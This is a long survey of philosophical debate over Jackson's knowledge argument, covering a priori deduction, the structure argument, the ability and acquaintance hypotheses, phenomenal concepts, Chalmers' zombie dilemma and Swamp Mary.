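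Chalmers and Jackson's argument does not require a definition of "water". They think we apply the word to a detailed description of the world in the same way that we apply "knowledge" to a described case. Suppose Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Almost everyone judges that Smith's belief is true but that he doesn't know it. They need no experiment to reach this verdict, nor a definition of knowledge, which philosophers have sought for decades without success.

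Ned Block's *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground* describes how we might do the same with an experience. If reflection on the concept of a mental state shows that it is the state with a certain causal role, and scientists find that a certain brain state has that role, the mental state is that brain state. But Mary already knows which state tomatoes cause and what it makes people do. If she still doesn't know how red looks, her question was not about a causal role.

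### Are ordinary reductions a priori?

Block and Stalnaker (1999), in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, deny that scientific reductions work this way. If they are right, nobody can deduce the facts about water or life from microphysics either. Everyone agrees that water is physical, so being unable to deduce the facts about experience would be no reason to think that experience is not physical.

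Some of their arguments concern definitions. For instance, they argue that "water" cannot mean "the unique waterish stuff around here", since there might turn out to be two such stuffs. Chalmers and Jackson reply that in such a case we would say there are two kinds of water, and that we can tell this by reflection alone, which tends to support their own view.

In another argument, Block and Stalnaker imagine a woman who doesn't know that water consists of molecules. She has a complete physical theory and a microphysical description of boiling water. They say that she can't deduce that the H2O is boiling, because for all she knows she lives on Twin Earth, where a liquid with a different composition, XYZ, fills the lakes. This seems right, but it shows only that she needs I as well as P. They also imagine "ghost heat", a non-physical substance that does everything molecular motion does. P would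 be true in a world with ghost heat, but heat would not simply be molecular motion, so the missing premise is T. Block and Stalnaker object that T isn't part of microphysics. Chalmers and Jackson agree, and say that they never claimed it was.

Block and Stalnaker's most serious objection is that armchair judgements need not be a priori. When we decide what would count as water if the lakes contained two liquids, we may be relying on theories and habits of inference learned from science, such as a preference for simple hypotheses. Someone with a different scientific education might reasonably decide otherwise. Our judgement would then rest on past experience, even though we made no new observations to reach it.

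Chalmers and Jackson's reply applies to any empirical belief that supposedly justifies our judgements about water, such as the belief that the world is fairly simple. We can also judge what would be water in a world that is not simple. If the belief influences that judgement too, it can't be what justifies it, because the belief would be false in that world. If the belief matters only when we consider simple worlds, we don't need to assume it, because we could work out from the description of such a world that it is simple. In either case, experience may explain how we acquired our concept of water without being our reason for applying it as we do.

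This is a good reply if our concepts settle in advance what to say about every possible world. Chalmers and Jackson admit that our concepts sometimes don't. When doctors learned that several diseases caused one syndrome, they came to use "rheumatism" for the syndrome, but they might as reasonably have kept it for the most common of the diseases. In such cases people partly stipulate the answer, so no one could have deduced it beforehand. *Blocking the A Priori Passage* objects more generally that Chalmers and Jackson cannot account for the principles needed to get from microphysics to facts about water without making their thesis trivial. The worry seems to be that if understanding "water" includes knowing how to apply it to any microphysical description, then it is trivial that people who understand the word can make the deduction.

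Even if Block and Stalnaker are right about deduction, water and experience still seem different. Chalmers and Jackson imagine someone who accepts that Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn* under the name "Mark Twain", along with everything else in the biography, but denies that Clemens was Twain. There is no further fact we could tell him. At most, he is undecided about how to use a name. Someone who knew everything about H2O and its place in our lives, but still wondered whether it was water, would be in a similar position. But when Mary wonders how red looks, she doesn't seem to be wondering how to use the word "red", since she can already apply it correctly to tomatoes.

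### The blue banana

Dennett uses the blue banana, which would not fool Mary, to make us take seriously the idea that she could work out how colours look. But from the brain scan that reveals the trick, she learns only that she is having the experience people call "seeing blue". She didn't strictly need the scan, because P already covers the state of every brain at every moment, and I specifies which brain is hers. She could have deduced the whole episode the night before, including the words she would use to complain about the banana.

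That is impressive, but it is a prediction, and Feigl's Martian could make the same kind of prediction about the mourners. Mary would know the night before that she was about to have the experience people call "seeing blue", and she might still wonder what it would be like. Dennett suspects that we think she learns something only because we forget how much complete knowledge would let her do, for instance with a brain scanner. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that other philosophers doubt that the intuition comes from any such mistake. If it did, it should weaken when someone reminds us of the scanner, and it doesn't seem to. Dennett can still insist that we have not really imagined knowing everything physical, but the banana example gives us no positive reason to think that a person who did know everything physical could deduce the look of blue.

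Dennett is also unimpressed by the idea of a priori deduction itself. In a later example of his, a robot puts itself into the state that seeing red would have left it in. Alter and Sven Walter objected that the robot deduces nothing about red by doing so. Dennett replied that their objection relies on an "improbable and extravagant" distinction between deduction and other ways of using one's knowledge to enlighten oneself.

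Alter defends the distinction with a case from geometry. You might prove from Euclid's axioms that the angles of a trapezoid add up to 360 degrees. Or a neuroscientist from the future might give you a device that puts your brain into the state of someone who knows the answer, but only if you first think about the axioms for a few seconds. You use the axioms both times and end up with the same knowledge, but only the proof is a deduction. Alter allows that someone might deduce what a missing shade of blue looks like from the shades around it. But that person already knows how the other shades look, which is the kind of knowledge Mary lacks.

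Deducing what red looks like seems distinct from finding it out in some other way, and Alter is right that the non-deducibility claim is only about deduction. Dennett could accept this and ask why the claim matters if Mary can find out what red looks like without deducing it. The answer depends on whether physicalism requires that the character of an experience be deducible from the physical facts.

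### Physical facts that we do not know

In *Russellian Monism or Nagelian Monism?*, Stoljar makes his suggestion about our ignorance more definite by distinguishing the physical properties that present-day science describes from those that an ideal science would describe. He grants that arguments like the one from zombies are persuasive against someone who thinks the properties described by present-day science are enough for experience. But these arguments presuppose that we know, at least in outline, what the relevant physical properties are. If an ideal science would describe properties of a different kind, we lack that knowledge, and what we seem able to conceive is a poor guide to what follows from the physical facts.

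McGinn similarly argues in *Apropos the Knowledge Argument* that the usual versions of the knowledge argument do not refute a theory of the brain that uses concepts we lack. He compares them to the undisputed point that knowledge of geometry never entails knowledge of experience.

Alter and others support the usual reply to Stoljar, that we need to know only what sort of facts Mary knows, with an argument about structure. Chalmers put it forward in 2002, and Alter developed it in 2016 into a version that Mărăşoiu (2020), in *The Structure and Dynamics Argument against Materialism Revisited*, discusses. It goes roughly like this:

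1. Every physical truth is purely structural.
2. Anything one can deduce from purely structural truths is itself purely structural.
3. Some truths about phenomenal character are not purely structural.
4. So there are truths about phenomenal character that nobody can deduce from the complete physical truth.

Structure is, roughly, how things are arranged and related, and dynamics is how the arrangement changes over time. If the premises are true, future discoveries will not help Mary, because they will only add more facts about structure and dynamics. Stoljar could avoid this conclusion by saying that some of the unknown physical facts aren't structural. But then he would be adopting the rival view that matter has a hidden nature behind its structure, which he wants to do without.

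If a structural truth is simply a truth about relations, Stoljar rejects all three premises. He sees no reason why physicists should be unable to describe properties that are not relations. One can deduce the shape of a region from the distances between its points, and a shape is not a relation between things. And some truths about consciousness concern relations, for instance that one pain is more intense than another.

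Alter answers the last objection by saying that such truths are not *solely* about relations, since this one is also about the intensity of pain. Stoljar replies that the same is true in physics, since the truth that the Earth is heavier than the Moon is also about the physical world. This example may not help him much, because a defender of the argument can say that, as far as physics goes, having a certain mass is just playing a certain part in the laws of motion, whereas the intensity of a pain seems to be more than the part it plays.

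Mărăşoiu objects to the first premise on different grounds. "A bowl of cherries is on the table" is a truth about physical objects, and he doesn't believe that anyone could translate it into the language of particles and fields without losing something. On his view, then, not every physical truth is structural, and if the argument shows that mind and matter are distinct, it also shows that a bowl of cherries is distinct from its particles. Defenders can restrict the premise to the truths in P and say, as Chalmers and Jackson do, that the truth about the cherries follows from P, Q, T and I without a translation. Anything the structural description leaves out about the cherries may just be how they look and taste.

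Derk Pereboom offered a better definition of structure. A brain's shape belongs to the brain itself, but the brain may have that shape only because its parts stand in certain relations to one another. Pereboom calls such a property comparatively intrinsic. A property is absolutely intrinsic if it belongs to the thing itself and no such relations among its parts are enough to guarantee it. On his version, physical truths never concern absolutely intrinsic properties, but some truths about phenomenal character do. The example of the points in space is no longer a problem, because the shape they make up is only comparatively intrinsic.

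The argument now depends mostly on the third premise. Stoljar thinks it is an open question whether the property of feeling as if one is touching velvet is absolutely intrinsic. Pereboom argued that introspection presents such properties as simple, but Stoljar doubts that anyone can discover by introspection that nothing else determines a property, and Pereboom has since told him that this is not his considered view. Pereboom also argued that we can conceive of all the relations being in place without the feeling. Stoljar replies that whether this is really conceivable depends on whether the feeling is absolutely intrinsic, which is the point in dispute. Both sides now seem to be relying on the same intuitions they had about zombies.

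Chalmers later defined structure by vocabulary instead. Replacing each special term in a physical theory, such as "electron", with "something" turns the theory into a long statement that there are things which behave in certain ways. A truth is structural if one can state it like this using only the words of logic and mathematics, words for laws, and words for space and time. But Chalmers also holds that words for space pick out whatever normally causes our spatial experiences. Stoljar points out that "there are things that cause spatial experiences" then counts as a structural truth, from which one can deduce that there are spatial experiences. Roelofs, in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, replies that a small change to the premise about consciousness, which is not ad hoc, avoids this result. It is also hard to see how Mary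 could learn anything about how red looks from the fact that there are spatial experiences.

This dispute matters for McClelland's dilemma in *The Knowledge Argument Is Either Indefensible or Redundant* (2019) because the argument from structure is the obvious candidate for the independent reason that would make Mary's story redundant. Stoljar lists McClelland among the philosophers who adopted Pereboom's version of the argument from structure.

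A 2023 proposal by Alter, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, may avoid both horns of the dilemma. Alter treats Mary's physical knowledge as exactly her knowledge of structure. We have a fair idea of what structural knowledge is, even if we don't know what physicists will discover, so our ignorance gives us less reason to distrust our judgement that she would still have something to learn. Her story would then support the premise that phenomenal character is not purely structural, and it would not be redundant. Stoljar's doubts would apply instead to the premise that everything physical is structural, which Mary's story does not support.

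### From "not deducible" to "not physical"

Even if the character of an experience can't be deduced from the physical facts, those facts might still fix it, as Broad saw, so physicalism could still be true. According to Carruthers, in *Reductive explanation and the 'explanatory gap'*, some writers who accept the gap infer dualism from it, including Chalmers and the early Jackson, while Levine, McGinn and Scott Sturgeon do not.

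Levine's *Materialism and Qualia* (1983) starts from Kripke's comparison of "pain is the firing of C-fibers" with "heat is the motion of molecules". If either statement is true, it is necessarily true. In *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, Levine distinguished two meanings of the complaint that physicalist theories leave out experience. It might mean that the world contains more than these theories describe, or that the theories do not explain why physical states have the character they do. He thought that arguments about what we can conceive support only the second.

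Chalmers and Jackson think that a physicalist who posits an identity between an experience and a brain state is in effect positing a basic law of nature. Suppose scientists find a certain brain state whenever people see red, and infer that the brain state and the experience are identical. With this identity as a premise, they can deduce from P, T and I who is seeing red and when. They could do the same, with exactly the same evidence, if the connection were a basic law, as a dualist believes. In both cases they need an extra premise that does not follow from anything more basic. The identity of genes with DNA is different, because someone who knew everything about what DNA does could deduce it. Chalmers and Jackson suggest that a basic law just is a regularity that nobody can deduce from anything further. The physicalist's identity would then be a basic law too.

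Block and Stalnaker reply that "identities don't have explanations". It is odd to ask *why* Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens, but Chalmers and Jackson think this is because the question sounds like a request for a cause. One can deduce that Twain is Clemens from the other facts of his life, and they think this deduction is all the explanation anyone needs.

A physicalist who accepts the non-deducibility claim therefore has to deny that everything the physical facts necessitate can be deduced from them. She can deny this generally, as Block and Stalnaker do, and say that the facts about water can't be deduced either. Or she can agree that the facts about water are deducible and treat experience as the one exception. Chalmers and Jackson report that Katalin Balog and Brian Loar accept something like this. The drawback of this second option is that it requires a necessary connection unlike any other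 we know of. How serious the drawback is depends on whether she can explain why deduction should fail in just this case. The usual suggestion is that it fails because phenomenal concepts are not concepts of anything that experiences do. We can work out which stuff is water from the description "fills the lakes", but Mary could not work out which brain states a phenomenal concept applies to from any description of what they do, even if physicalism were true.

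## What a person gains on first having an experience

Most people think that when Mary first sees red, she gains something her lectures had not given her. Physicalists have described this gain in three main ways. She may acquire abilities, become acquainted with a property she had already studied, or come to think of a fact she already knew under a new concept. The choice matters because the non-deducibility claim is about truths. If Mary gains only abilities or acquaintance, there may be no truth that she failed to deduce, and her case would no longer support the claim.

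### Abilities instead of facts

In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) considered someone who has never tasted Vegemite, a yeast-based condiment. He agreed with the opponents of physicalism that no lesson in physics or physiology will tell this person what it tastes like. But he denied that the first taste supplies a special sort of information. On his view, the taster gains abilities to recognise the taste, to imagine it, and to use his imagination to predict his own behaviour, such as whether he would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis found it unsurprising that lessons don't give people these abilities.

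According to the ability hypothesis, a person who first has an experience gains abilities. Laurence Nemirow defended this view in a 1979 dissertation, and he later argued that knowing what an experience is like is knowing how to imagine having it. Lewis's *What Experience Teaches* (1988) lists the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience.

Lewis described a machine with two parts to show why a description might not supply such abilities. One part is a data bank that stores what people tell it, reasons with it and answers questions. The other makes a template of any pattern it is shown and uses the template to recognise the pattern later. There is no reason to think the machine must also be able to make a template from a description in the data bank. If it has a full description of a pattern but no template, it lacks an ability, not information. Lewis thought people might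 be rather like that. If they are, Mary's difficulty is partly an accident of how people are built, since an engineer could presumably add the missing ability to the machine.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his main argument roughly as follows:

1. Knowing what an experience is like consists either in having phenomenal information or in having certain abilities.
2. If there is phenomenal information, physicalism is false.
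3. The ability hypothesis is compatible with physicalism and explains everything that phenomenal information would explain.
4. So we should prefer the ability hypothesis.

Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, warns that Lewis's postscript uses "information" in a special sense, in which gaining information means ruling out possibilities that were open before. This explains the second step. If Mary knew everything physical and still had possibilities left to rule out, those possibilities would be physically alike and differ in some other way, which a physicalist can't allow. But on this definition, the first step leaves out the option that Mary learns a truth without ruling out any way the world could have been, so another physicalist might reject that step.

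Lewis can accept that people learn facts from new experiences. Janet Levin objected to his ability hypothesis that someone who sees an unfamiliar colour surely learns how it resembles other colours. Michael Tye replied that this is consistent with the hypothesis, provided that the person could have learned the same facts in some other way.

Earl Conee's objection is more difficult. He imagined a woman, Martha, who is very good at visualising shades that lie between shades she has seen. She has seen burgundy and fire red but never cherry red, and someone tells her that cherry red is midway between them. Martha is now able to imagine cherry red. But as long as she doesn't actually do it, she doesn't know what cherry red is like, so having the ability isn't enough. Conee and Alter also described a person who can't visualise colours at all and is staring attentively at something green. She seems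 to know what green is like while she is looking at it, so the ability isn't necessary either. (Amy Kind argues that Mary could already imagine red in her room, in which case the power to imagine it can't be what she gains.)

These cases count most directly against Nemirow, who mentioned only imagination. In *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument*, Raymont (1999) argued against the broader view that knowing what an experience is like is the same as having the abilities to imagine, remember and recognise it. If that view were right, all three abilities would be necessary. Memory isn't, because someone can learn what an experience is like while first having it, before there is anything to remember. A defender could require only some of the abilities, but Raymont also cited evidence that people can recognise, without inference, a type of visual experience they have never had,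 which suggests that recognition alone isn't enough.

Alter asks whether the knowledge could survive the loss of the abilities. In his example, a man who has seen red injures his brain and for a few weeks can't imagine, recognise or remember the colour. The abilities then return, although he has seen nothing red in the meantime. Alter modelled the case on Noam Chomsky's discussion of aphasia, the loss of the ability to use language. A Spanish speaker who recovers from aphasia recovers Spanish rather than Chinese, which Chomsky took as a sign that she had known Spanish all along. The comparison is suggestive, but something in the man's brain could restore his abilities without being knowledge, so Lewis could say that the man didn't know what red was like during those weeks.

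Gertler's complaint seems to me-independent of such cases, since it concerns the order of explanation.

She points out that people can recognise an experience of red by its quality because they know what seeing red is like, and that their ability to recognise it doesn't explain that knowledge. Feigl's claim that the blind lack only the ability to label colours faces a similar difficulty.

Mary can also reason with what she learns, as she could with a fact. Brian Loar noticed that she can think "if seeing red is like this, then it is not like that". An ability can't be the "if" part of a thought. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this kind of reasoning as a characteristic mark of knowledge of truths.

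Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson went further in 2001, arguing that know-how in general is knowledge of facts. On their view, to know how to imagine red is to know of some method that it is a way for oneself to imagine red. One must know this "under a practical mode of presentation", which is roughly how someone thinks of a method when she is ready to use it. Mary would then gain factual knowledge after all. Yuri Cath replied that she needn't learn a new proposition. In her room she could know only theoretically that a certain method is a way to imagine red, and outside she comes to know the same proposition practically. Stoljar also thinks, in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience*, that Lewis can answer the objection.

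I think the objection does less damage than it first appears to.

The fact is about a method of imagining, and a physicalist has no reason to regard it as non-physical. If Stanley and Williamson are right, the ability hypothesis becomes a version of the view that Mary knows an old fact in a new way.

Cath's *Knowing What It Is Like* explores a tension between two plausible ideas about knowing what an experience is like. One is that it requires having had the experience, and the other is that it requires knowing an answer to the question "what is it like?". The ability hypothesis fits the first idea better than the second. Tasting Vegemite is an obvious way to gain the ability to recognise it, but an ability doesn't seem to be an answer to a question.

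### Meeting a property already known

Conee himself proposed that Mary gains a third kind of knowledge, neither knowledge of facts nor know-how. He held that to know something by acquaintance is to be familiar with it in the most direct way a person can be aware of it, which for a quality means experiencing it. Mary could therefore know every fact about the quality of red experiences, including which experiences have it and when, and still not be acquainted with it. Descriptions don't supply acquaintance, just as reading everything about a city is not the same as going there.

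Tye came to this view in 2009. In 2000 he had defended a compromise, on which someone knows what an experience is like if she either has Lewis's abilities or is currently thinking of the experience, by introspection, as "this". He required the thought because Mary might be distracted when she first sees something red. She would then have the experience and be able to think about it, but she wouldn't yet know what it was like.

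The distracted Mary is also a problem for a careless version of the acquaintance hypothesis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "acquaintance" sometimes means an experience and sometimes a kind of knowledge. If it means an experience, the hypothesis is trivial, since nobody denies that Mary has new experiences. If it means knowledge, Conee has to show that no knowledge of facts comes with it. Alter thinks some does, because acquaintance with the quality lets Mary know, in a way she couldn't before, that other people's experiences have it.

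Gertler objects that a physicalist can't explain why having an experience should be the most direct way of getting to know its quality. Conee takes the quality to be a physical property, and people don't generally learn about their physical properties just by having them. Someone can have high blood pressure for years and only find out from a machine. Gertler thinks that a property dualist, who holds that experiences have non-physical properties, can explain the difference. Perhaps the dualist would say that these properties are by nature present to whoever has them. That isn't much of an explanation, but the physicalist can't simply give the same one, since nothing in a neurological description of the property suggests that it has this nature.

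Robert Howell argues that every other physicalist reply to the knowledge argument depends on acquaintance. If he is right, the problem affects those replies too. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter, and later Alex Grzankowski and Tye, combine the second account with the third. They hold that what someone believes depends partly on how she is acquainted with the things her belief is about. On this view, Mary's new acquaintance with a property she already knew of gives her new beliefs, and new factual knowledge, about it.

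### An old fact under a new concept

Someone can know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is one, although both are Venus and there is only one fact to know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most physicalist philosophers answer the knowledge argument in a similar way. They hold that Mary's neurological concept and her new phenomenal concept refer to the same physical property, but that nobody can tell this by reasoning alone, so she couldn't have deduced her new knowledge from what she knew before.

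This account is attractive partly because it explains why the knowledge argument seems convincing. Carruthers and Veillet observe in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* that however much physical information someone has, she can always think that all of it might be true and *this* feeling might still be absent. If her ability to think this follows from how the concepts work, it isn't evidence of a further fact.

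But the comparison with Venus also suggests an objection, which Stephen White developed in detail. People think of Venus in two ways because it has two properties, being visible in the morning and being visible in the evening. If Mary's new concept likewise picks out a brain state by a further property, such as how it feels, that property may be non-physical. Physicalists have therefore looked for a concept that picks out the experience without relying on any further property.

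Loar proposed that phenomenal concepts are recognitional, like the concept of someone who can pick out a kind of cactus as "one of those" without knowing any botany. She recognises the cactus by how it looks, which is a further property of it. When she recognises an experience of red, Loar thought, no further appearance comes between her and the experience. The physical property triggers the concept, and the concept refers to that property directly. Mary lacked the concept in her room because nothing there had triggered it. Joseph Levine objects that directness in this sense doesn't explain how the experience is present to the person thinking about it, since smoke can trigger an alarm without any intervening thought and without the alarm being acquainted with smoke.

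David Papineau's quotational account compares thinking about an experience to quoting a word. A writer can refer to a word by putting it between quotation marks, and Papineau suggested that a thought about an experience has the form "that state: ___", where the experience itself fills the blank. Mary couldn't fill it before her release. Papineau had given up this version by 2007, but *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (Balog 2012) defends a developed form of it. Balog says that any pattern of neurons can make up a thought about water, as long as it has the right causal connection with water. But when someone in pain thinks about that pain, the pain is part of the thought, and that is why the thought is about pain. Thoughts about past pains, or other people's, depend on thoughts of this first kind.

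This explains why a lecture isn't enough, since no lecture contains an experience of red. It also gives a sense in which the experience is present in the thought. Levine doubts this is the right sense, because something can be physically part of a thought without the thinker being aware of it.

John Perry compared Mary's discovery to learning that today is Sunday. When she sees the sky and thinks "so having blue experiences is like *this*", the word "this" refers to a physical property of her experience. She couldn't have had that thought earlier, but a fact she already knew makes it true. A critic can ask how she picks out the property when she thinks "this". Someone who says "this table" can usually add that it is the table to her left. If Mary can add only that it is the state that feels a certain way, the account still needs the feeling as a further property.

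Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, gives two other reasons to think that Mary learns more than Perry allows. The first is that ignorance about "I" and "now" depends on one's perspective, but ignorance of how a tomato looks to Mary does not. John could know every objective fact and still not realise that he is John, but nobody else who knew those facts could be ignorant of that. Mary didn't know how a tomato would look to her until she saw one, and other people could fail to know it too, however much physics and neuroscience they had learned. The second reason is that Mary can discover by introspection that this state is such-and-such, where "such-and-such" expresses her new concept of how red looks. This discovery is informative, but it wouldn't be if the new concept meant only "this state", because she would then have discovered only that this state is this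 state.

Chalmers had drawn the distinctions behind this argument in 2003. A relational concept of phenomenal red picks it out by its connections, for example as the quality that ripe tomatoes usually cause in people. Mary can have that concept in her room. A pure phenomenal concept picks out the quality by what it is like in itself. Marianna acquires this kind of concept from the coloured slides before she knows which of them matches the sky. Pure concepts can be direct or standing. A person forms a direct concept by attending to a quality while experiencing it, and the concept lasts no longer than the experience. A standing concept remains afterwards, so she can shut her eyes and still think about how red looks. Balog's account applies most easily to direct concepts. But people know what red is like even while asleep or looking at grass, and this ordinary knowledge involves standing concepts.

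Robert Stalnaker proposed a different way Mary's knowledge might depend on her situation. In one example, a bomb disposal expert points at the ground and says a bomb there will explode within five minutes. Stalnaker thinks someone elsewhere can't know quite what the expert knows, even with the exact coordinates and time. Stoljar replies that someone elsewhere couldn't even entertain the expert's thought, whereas Mary in her room can wonder whether what she later learns is true.

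### Terms that cannot be taken apart

William Lycan explains the new concept with a computational theory of mind. He holds that introspection is a kind of inner perception, in which one part of the mind represents the states of another. When Mary first sees blue, her inner monitor produces a new mental word for the state it detects. The word is primitive, meaning that it isn't short for any description, and no other person's word for that state could have the same role that it has in her thinking. Lycan concludes that it has no synonym in English, so Mary's English lectures couldn't have taught her the word, and she can't pass it on to anyone by talking.

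McDermott (2014), in *The Logic of Qualia*, describes in more detail how a system's terms for its own states might resist analysis. He supposes that the visual system represents the colour of a surface by three numbers, for its lightness, how green it is as opposed to red, and how yellow as opposed to blue. One patch might have the values 87, 0.35 and 0.05, and another 85, 0.3 and 0.08. The second is less green, so a person who looks at both will judge it redder. But she can't report the 0.3, because the term for the colour is locked. She can compare it with other colour terms but has no access to the numbers inside. (McDermott uses logical formulas to express what the brain represents, and doesn't claim that it contains any.)

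Locked terms aren't yet qualia on his theory, since we also lock our terms for lengths. He thinks it would seem absurd to ask what about two lengths lets us compare them. But if someone asks what about redness distinguishes it from greenness, we feel there must be an answer. The real answer lies in neural machinery we can't inspect, so we posit an intrinsic quality for each colour and suppose that we tell colours apart by consulting it.

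Mary, then, acquires new terms, along with unjustified but almost irresistible beliefs about intrinsic qualities. She doesn't acquire knowledge, so her case doesn't refute physicalism. McDermott compares her to an intelligent duckling who knows all about imprinting but can't tell from that knowledge how her life will change when she sees the animal she takes for her mother.

This account explains a good deal from few assumptions. It predicts that people will find colours easy to compare but hard to describe, and that they will insist there is something more to say. But McDermott also writes that what Mary doesn't know beforehand is what it will be like to hold these beliefs, which seems to raise the original question again. The remark is also awkward given McDermott's objection to how the phrase "what it's like" is used in this debate.

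His theory also applies to machines. He thinks a robot car stops at a red light without experiencing anything, and that a distracted driver may do the same. Robots would be conscious if they modeled their own perceptual systems the way we model ours. They wouldn't have to believe in qualia, however, because a robot could stop explaining when it reached its locked terms, unless someone built the human mistake into it.

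### A dilemma for every version

Physicalists who rely on phenomenal concepts hope to explain in physical terms why we can't find a physical explanation of experience. Chalmers calls this "the next best thing" to having one, but argues that no account of phenomenal concepts can do it.

P is again the complete microphysical truth. Let C be the claim that people have whatever special feature the account attributes to them, such as having thoughts that contain the experiences they are about. Let E describe our epistemic situation, including whether our beliefs about experience are true, whether they are justified, and whether they tell us anything substantial. The physicalist needs P to explain C and C to explain E. Chalmers has in mind the sort of explanation that makes it transparent why something is so, and he thinks that an explanation of this sort fails if we can conceive of the first thing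 without the second. His argument, in its short form, is then:

1. We can conceive of P without E.
2. If so, we can conceive either of P without C or of C without E.
3. If we can conceive of P without C, P doesn't explain C.
4. If we can conceive of C without E, C doesn't explain E.
5. So either P doesn't explain C, or C doesn't explain E.

To support the first premise, he introduces Mary's zombie twin, Zombie Mary. The physicalists he is addressing agree that such a creature is conceivable, though they think it impossible. When Zombie Mary leaves her room, she can now sort red things from others, and perhaps she learns that she is in "this" state now. But she doesn't seem to learn anything corresponding to what Mary learns, because there is nothing for her to learn about. Similarly, if two zombies argued about whether anyone is conscious, the one who denied it would seem to be right.

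On the first horn, zombies could lack the feature. Suppose it is direct acquaintance with experiences. That would help to explain why Mary learns more than Zombie Mary, but no one could predict such acquaintance from the physics of the brain. There would then be an explanatory gap between brains and concepts, like the one between brains and experiences.

On the second horn, the feature is modest enough that anything physically like us must have it. It might be an ability to recognise one's own brain states, or a lack of inferential connections between two sets of beliefs. Zombie Mary would therefore have it too, so it can't explain why Mary knows something that Zombie Mary doesn't. In an earlier paper, Balog imagined "Yogis" who can directly recognise brain states that have no feeling. Chalmers replies that a Yogi who enters a new state of this kind learns only that this sort of state is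 this sort of state.

Some physicalists say that Zombie Mary does learn something just as good, about states that play the role in her life that experiences play in ours. Chalmers answers that when people conceive of a zombie, they conceive of a creature whose inner life is much poorer than ours, rather than equally rich but different. Murillo-Lara objects instead that zombies are the wrong creatures for the test. They don't share our epistemic situation because they lack a kind of mental state that we have, and if sharing that situation requires having all our psychological attributes, zombies can't be used to support the second horn.

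Balog accepts both of the conclusions that were meant to count against her view. She points out that we can describe the special feature in phenomenal or physical terms. If we describe it in phenomenal terms, as having thoughts that contain states there is something it is like to be in, it explains our epistemic situation, but P doesn't explain it. If we describe it in physical terms, it follows from P but doesn't explain what Mary learns. But according to physicalism, both descriptions are of the same fact. Whether one fact makes another intelligible may depend on how we describe them, so Chalmers has found a second gap in our understanding rather than a gap in the world. She thinks the same account of phenomenal concepts deals with both gaps.

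This shows that the physicalist's position is consistent, which is most of what Balog wants to show. She is answering people who think they can infer a priori from an explanatory gap that physicalism is false, and she admits that they aren't rationally compelled to change their minds either. Chalmers can fairly say that the strategy promised more. A physicalist who already has reasons to think that the two descriptions are of one fact can use Balog's account to say what phenomenal concepts are like, but the account doesn't supply those reasons. Chalmers and Balog still agree that Mary couldn't have deduced what she learns.

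### Whether the concept requires the experience

Nearly all of this assumes that Mary can't have a phenomenal concept of red until she has had an experience of red. Derek Ball and Tye denied this in 2009. They started from social externalism, the view that what a person's concepts are about depends partly on the people she talks to. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still wonder whether the tree outside is an elm, because she means by "elm" what the experts mean. Mary has talked to many people who have seen red, or at least read their work. On this view, she can use their concept by deferring to them, and when she wonders in her room what it is like to see red, she is already using the concept she will use outside.

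If no concept requires the experience, there are no phenomenal concepts of the kind the third account needs. Ball thinks the knowledge argument also relies on such concepts and so fails too. Mary does seem able to think about the look of red before she sees it. Stoljar assumed this when he said, against Stalnaker, that she could wonder about the very thing she later learns.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alter replies that having a concept differs from mastering it. A person who defers to experts about elms has the concept of an elm without having mastered it. Mary likewise has the concept of phenomenal red in her room, but she masters it only when she sees colours, and this mastery is the progress she makes. A defender of the knowledge argument can accept everything Ball and Tye say about deference and add that mastery requires the experience.

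This answer is good but incomplete, because it still needs an account of what mastery of this concept is. A person can master the concept of an elm by reading a botany book, and it is unclear why Mary, who has read every book about red, should need anything else. If mastery is the ability to recognise and imagine the experience, this answer is a version of the ability hypothesis. If it is acquaintance with the quality, Gertler's questions for Conee apply here too. Mastery also may not require having had the experience. Alter himself thinks that if lightning happened to rearrange Mary's brain into the state that seeing a rose would have left it in, she would know what red is like without ever having seen it.

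## Putting oneself into the brain state without the experience

The words "or one of its kind" in the experience requirement allow for cases like David Hume's missing shade of blue, where someone who has never seen the shade can fill it in from the neighbouring ones. Alter adds that a person who has seen red, white and blue separately may be able to deduce from a detailed description how an American flag looks. In both cases the person has already had closely related experiences.

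In 1966 Peter Unger imagined scientists building a man who has had no experiences but matches, cell for cell, another man who has seen red and knows what it is like. The original man still knows this while he is looking at grass and thinking about lunch, so something in his brain must preserve the knowledge, and the copy's brain has it too. In another version, the parts of the copy come together by chance. Lewis, Stoljar and Alter later imagined surgeons operating on a person who has never seen red so that her brain has structures like those in the brains of people who have.

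The best-known case of this kind is Swamp Mary, whom Daniel Dennett credits to Gabriel Love. Just before Mary is released and sees a red rose, lightning strikes her and, by coincidence, puts her brain into the state that seeing the rose would have left it in. The lightning gives her only the lasting effects of having seen the rose, such as a readiness to recognise red, without making her hallucinate one.

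Jackson came to agree that it was always a mistake to say that someone must have experienced red to know what it is like. In a 1998 passage that Alter quotes, he says that seeing red leaves a memory trace, which sustains our knowledge of what red is like when we are not seeing it. He adds that "false 'memory' traces are enough" for this knowledge.

One might object that Swamp Mary doesn't *know* what red is like, because she is right only by luck, and a lucky guess isn't knowledge. On some theories, a person also knows something only if it helped cause her belief. Alter replies that these theories may not apply to phenomenal knowledge, and that luck plays no part in the surgical cases. He also thinks the dispute is partly about the word "know". Whatever we call Swamp Mary's state, it is strikingly similar to the one Mary would be in if she saw a rose and then went back into her room.

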